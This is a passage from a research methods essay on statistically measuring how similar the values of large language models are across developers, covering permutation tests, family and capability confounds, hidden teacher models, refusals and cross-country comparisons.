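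A common way to write this regression in statistical software gives each model two intercepts, one for pairs where it is listed first and one for pairs where it is listed second. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), which compares pairs of languages, instead uses a multiple-membership model, in which each language has a single effect that applies to every pair that includes it.

### Sixty-six pairs from four developers

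Twelve models, three from each of four developers, form 66 pairs. Twelve of these pairs share a developer and 54 don't. The pairs aren't independent, because each model belongs to 11 of them. Random intercepts for each model account for a model that generally agrees or disagrees with the others, but not for similarities between developers. If Anthropic's and Google's models happen to be alike, all nine pairs with one model from each will have high similarity for the same reason. The sample size for a claim about developers in general is four, the number of developers.

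Resampling the pairs doesn't solve this. *Where meanings converge and diverge* resampled whole pairs of languages, but notes that pairs with a language in common still depend on each other.

A permutation test like the one Itzhak and colleagues used can account for the structure of the data. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the developers' names among the twelve models, giving each name to three models, and recalculates the gap in average similarity between same-developer pairs and other pairs. The p-value is the proportion of arrangements, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real one. Twelve models can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways, so the test can detect a strong pattern. Shuffling the labels of the 66 pairs would be a mistake because it would create impossible arrangements in which model A shares a developer with model B, and B with model C, but A doesn't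 share one with C.

If the question concerns a property of the developers, such as their country, a permutation test has to keep all of a developer's models in the same group. Two American and two Chinese developers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) has the same limit because it divides four directions in a model's activations into two pairs, and it warns readers not to treat the p-values as evidence. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared three models from providers based in China with six others, which allows 84 arrangements and a minimum p-value of about 0.012. That calculation treats every model as a separate unit, so it overstates the evidence if several models come from one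 provider.

For a property that varies within families, such as capability, the researcher should shuffle values only within each family. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found a correlation of 0.839 across 21 models between one internal measure and a score for transfer between languages. Shuffling across all models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling within families gave 0.405, so the evidence for a relationship came mostly from differences between families. The same could be true of the link between capability and value similarity that Mazeika and colleagues reported, since most of their models came from two families.

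One large model family can also produce the whole effect. *TokenPrint* (2026), which identifies related models by their choice of tokens, checked for this by leaving out each lineage in turn. With all lineages included, a same-lineage pair was more similar than a cross-lineage pair 85.9% of the time. With one lineage left out, the figure ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%, so no single lineage produced the whole effect.

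### How much a shared developer explains

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a regression of this kind in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta a series of choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always pick an AI agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. They then swapped the two styles of feedback and asked the models to predict the user's choice. A model could follow the value (avoiding harm) or the superficial feature (frequent feedback). On average, models followed the value only 30% of the time.

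Pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. Agreement was 76.84% for models from the same developer and 72.2% for models from different developers. The regression, with only a shared-developer term and random intercepts, estimated the difference at 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.8.

With two options, one might expect 50% agreement by chance. But all nine models usually followed the superficial feature, so they would agree more often than that even if their answers to individual questions were unrelated. If model i follows the value with probability pᵢ, the expected agreement is

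pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

The published rates range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Applying the formula to every pair gives the following:

| Pairs | Number | Observed agreement | Expected from the models' rates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same developer** | 12 | 76.8% | 59.7% | 17.1 |
| **Different developers** | 24 | 72.2% | 57.1% | 15.1 |
| **All** | 36 | 74% | 58.0% | 16 |

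More than half of the raw 4.6-point gap would be expected from the models' overall rates. Even the full gap is small compared with the agreement between different developers' models, none of which can be explained by a shared developer. That agreement was 15 points above the level expected from the models' rates and 22 points above 50%.

The estimate of the developer effect mostly reflects OpenAI's models, which make up 10 of the 12 same-developer pairs. Ashkinaze and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04 from the regression and one below 0.001 from a simpler test, but the simpler test ignores the dependence between pairs. The benchmark measures how models interpret somebody else's preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about the models' own values.

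De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured opinions more directly. They gave nine models 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". In each test, the model saw a list of which opinion every other agent supported and then chose one itself. The researchers fitted the probability of choosing the first opinion with

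P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m runs from −1, if all the other agents support the second opinion, to 1, if they all support the first. Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is its own bias. If h is 0.4, the model is evenly split when 70% of the other agents support the second opinion (m = −0.4).

They then correlated the models' biases across the opinion pairs. Most correlations were positive, and they were stronger within a family, for example between the two Gemma 3 models, than between families. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had intermediate correlations with the open models. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the general agreement to overlapping training text and similar alignment goals, but their comparison can't distinguish between the two. The nine models also come from only four developers, and four of the nine are Alibaba's Qwen models. The order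 of the opinions within each pair is arbitrary, but reversing some pairs would change the correlations, though not the cosine similarities.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how alike models from the same family are. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), models represented people in policy negotiations, and results varied much less among Gemini models than among models from different providers. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested two models from each of five families on opinion experiments and found consistent similarity only between the two Mistral models.

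In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.827 on average, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. Models can therefore agree strongly without a detectable family effect, at least for factual estimates.

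### Capability and release date

More capable models may agree more often, even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, they did so about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were random. A regression predicted 2.2 percentage points more agreement if the two models came from the same company, and 13.5 points more if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

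After correcting the similarities for reliability, a researcher can adjust for capability by adding both models' benchmark scores, and their product, to the regression. But this can also remove part of a real developer effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14–34% of the differences in models' scores on a knowledge and reasoning test to company-specific effects. If a company's data makes its models both more accurate and more alike in their values, the estimated effect of capability will include part of the company's effect.

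To account for release date, the regression needs both the time between the two models' releases and their average release date. A single variable for "same period" would treat two models from 2024 like two from 2026, although Nakayashiki and Watanabe found much stronger agreement between the later models on their task. Even with both variables, the regression can't show which change over time led to the stronger agreement.

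*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that successive releases in the same model family had different value profiles. The developer coefficient may therefore be smaller in a sample that spans three years than in one that spans three months. Comparing only models released within the same few months would reduce this effect, but it would leave few pairs from the same developer.

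### Shared suppliers and hidden teachers

Two developers may buy preference data from the same contractor or train on the same public dataset. The regression can include a variable for each known supplier and a measure of how much disclosed training data two models share. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their suppliers or training data, so a 0 often means "unknown". If every developer uses a dataset, its effect is again part of β₀.

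Undisclosed teacher models cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Counting such pairs as unrelated makes the developer effect look smaller than it is.

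One control is to repeat the analysis without pairs of models that distillation tests or public accusations have linked. Another is to use only open models with well-documented ancestry and check whether those from different developers are as similar as closed models from different developers. Neither control removes undetected connections, and well-documented models often share teacher models too.

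### Expected answers and refusals

Models may agree on a question because it has one socially expected answer. Researchers can give less weight to common answers, as *The One-Word Census* did when it compared one-word answers from 105 models. It ignored matches on the most popular answer and weighted the others by −log₂ of the answer's share, so an answer that one model in 16 gives counts four times as much as one that half of them give. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was a relative. If models had only general tendencies to avoid the most popular answers or to choose the next most popular, the expected number would be 43.0. But models can also share a default second choice. When asked to name an inventor, models that did not choose Edison chose Tesla 95% of the time.

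A more general method is to separate what all models say about an item from what is particular to each. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as arousal and morality. Rating k of word i by model j is

y_ijk = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ι_ij + ε_ijk

where μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the models' shared view of the word, βⱼ is the model's tendency to give high or low ratings, ι_ij is its particular view of that word, and ε_ijk is noise. The shared view accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and the particular view for 16.9%.

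Correlating the ι values of two models would show whether they agree on more than the consensus and a general tendency to rate things highly. It would also remove the consensus, which is most of what a study of convergence is meant to explain. The chance level would also change. If n models vary equally around their average, the average correlation between their deviations is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 for ten models, so a correlation of zero would be above average.

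A better baseline for convergence is what people say. If two models' scores correlate at r_AB, and at r_AH and r_BH with the average human answers, the partial correlation

(r_AB − r_AH r_BH) / √((1 − r_AH²)(1 − r_BH²))

measures the agreement that human opinion doesn't account for. Suppose the models correlate at 0.80 with each other and 0.60 with people. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.69, so most of their agreement would remain. This control can't remove answers that people expect only from an AI assistant. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, all 20 models strongly disliked answering questions that asked for ethical judgments.

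That dislike may be related to refusals. A researcher can control for refusals by adding the similarity of two models' refusals to the regression. This doesn't control for subtler avoidance, such as a balanced answer that never reaches a conclusion. Requiring models to choose an option would prevent such answers, but it might also exaggerate slight preferences.

### Models from different countries

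Comparing models from different countries can rule out some causes. Chinese developers have to follow government rules on political content that don't apply to American developers. If models from both countries favour a carbon tax, the common cause can't be a rule or a group of human raters found in only one country.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked 106 models, including American and Chinese ones, 150,000 questions each. They scored the answers on ten basic values, such as security and hedonism, and compared them with survey answers from about 95,000 people, sorted into five types. Of the 12 models they list as closed, nine were closest to a type that includes only 10.5% of people. These nine included all six OpenAI models, as well as DeepSeek's chat model and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Kimi K2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same three highest values in the same order: stimulation, self-direction and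 hedonism.

Neither a model's country nor its company reliably predicted which type it was closest to. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was closest to the same type as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were closest to different types. The types are coarse, though, and two models of the same type could still disagree on many individual questions.

Models from different countries aren't fully independent. Chinese developers also train on English web pages, and Waight and colleagues found signs that several commercial models had learned from Chinese state-controlled news. Some Chinese developers may also have used American models as teachers. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi-K2's use of tools resembled Claude's more than GPT-5's. That difference is harder to explain if all agents are converging on similar behavior.

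To look for the effect of national rules, a researcher can compare questions that the rules cover, such as Taiwan's status, with questions that they don't, such as euthanasia. Suppose models from the same country have a similarity of 0.70 on both sets, while models from different countries have 0.30 on the covered questions and 0.65 on the others. The gap is then 0.40 on the covered questions and 0.05 on the others, so 0.35 is specific to the covered subjects. The rules may have caused this, but so may differences between Chinese and English web pages about Taiwan.

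Asking every question in both English and Chinese helps show whether the prompt's language affects the answers. If Qwen agrees with GPT-5 about Taiwan in English but not in Chinese, its answers depend partly on language. This doesn't show whether the difference comes from the Chinese pretraining text or from post-training, because Alibaba may have post-trained the model differently in each language.

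A more independent comparison would need a model pretrained only on text written in one language before ChatGPT, then post-trained on examples written by people. This model would not have learned from a chatbot's outputs, and it would share much less training text with the other models. If it still agreed with them, this could be because people in many countries have the same preferences and write about them in their own languages. The comparison would therefore also need a human baseline from surveys of people who speak the model's language.
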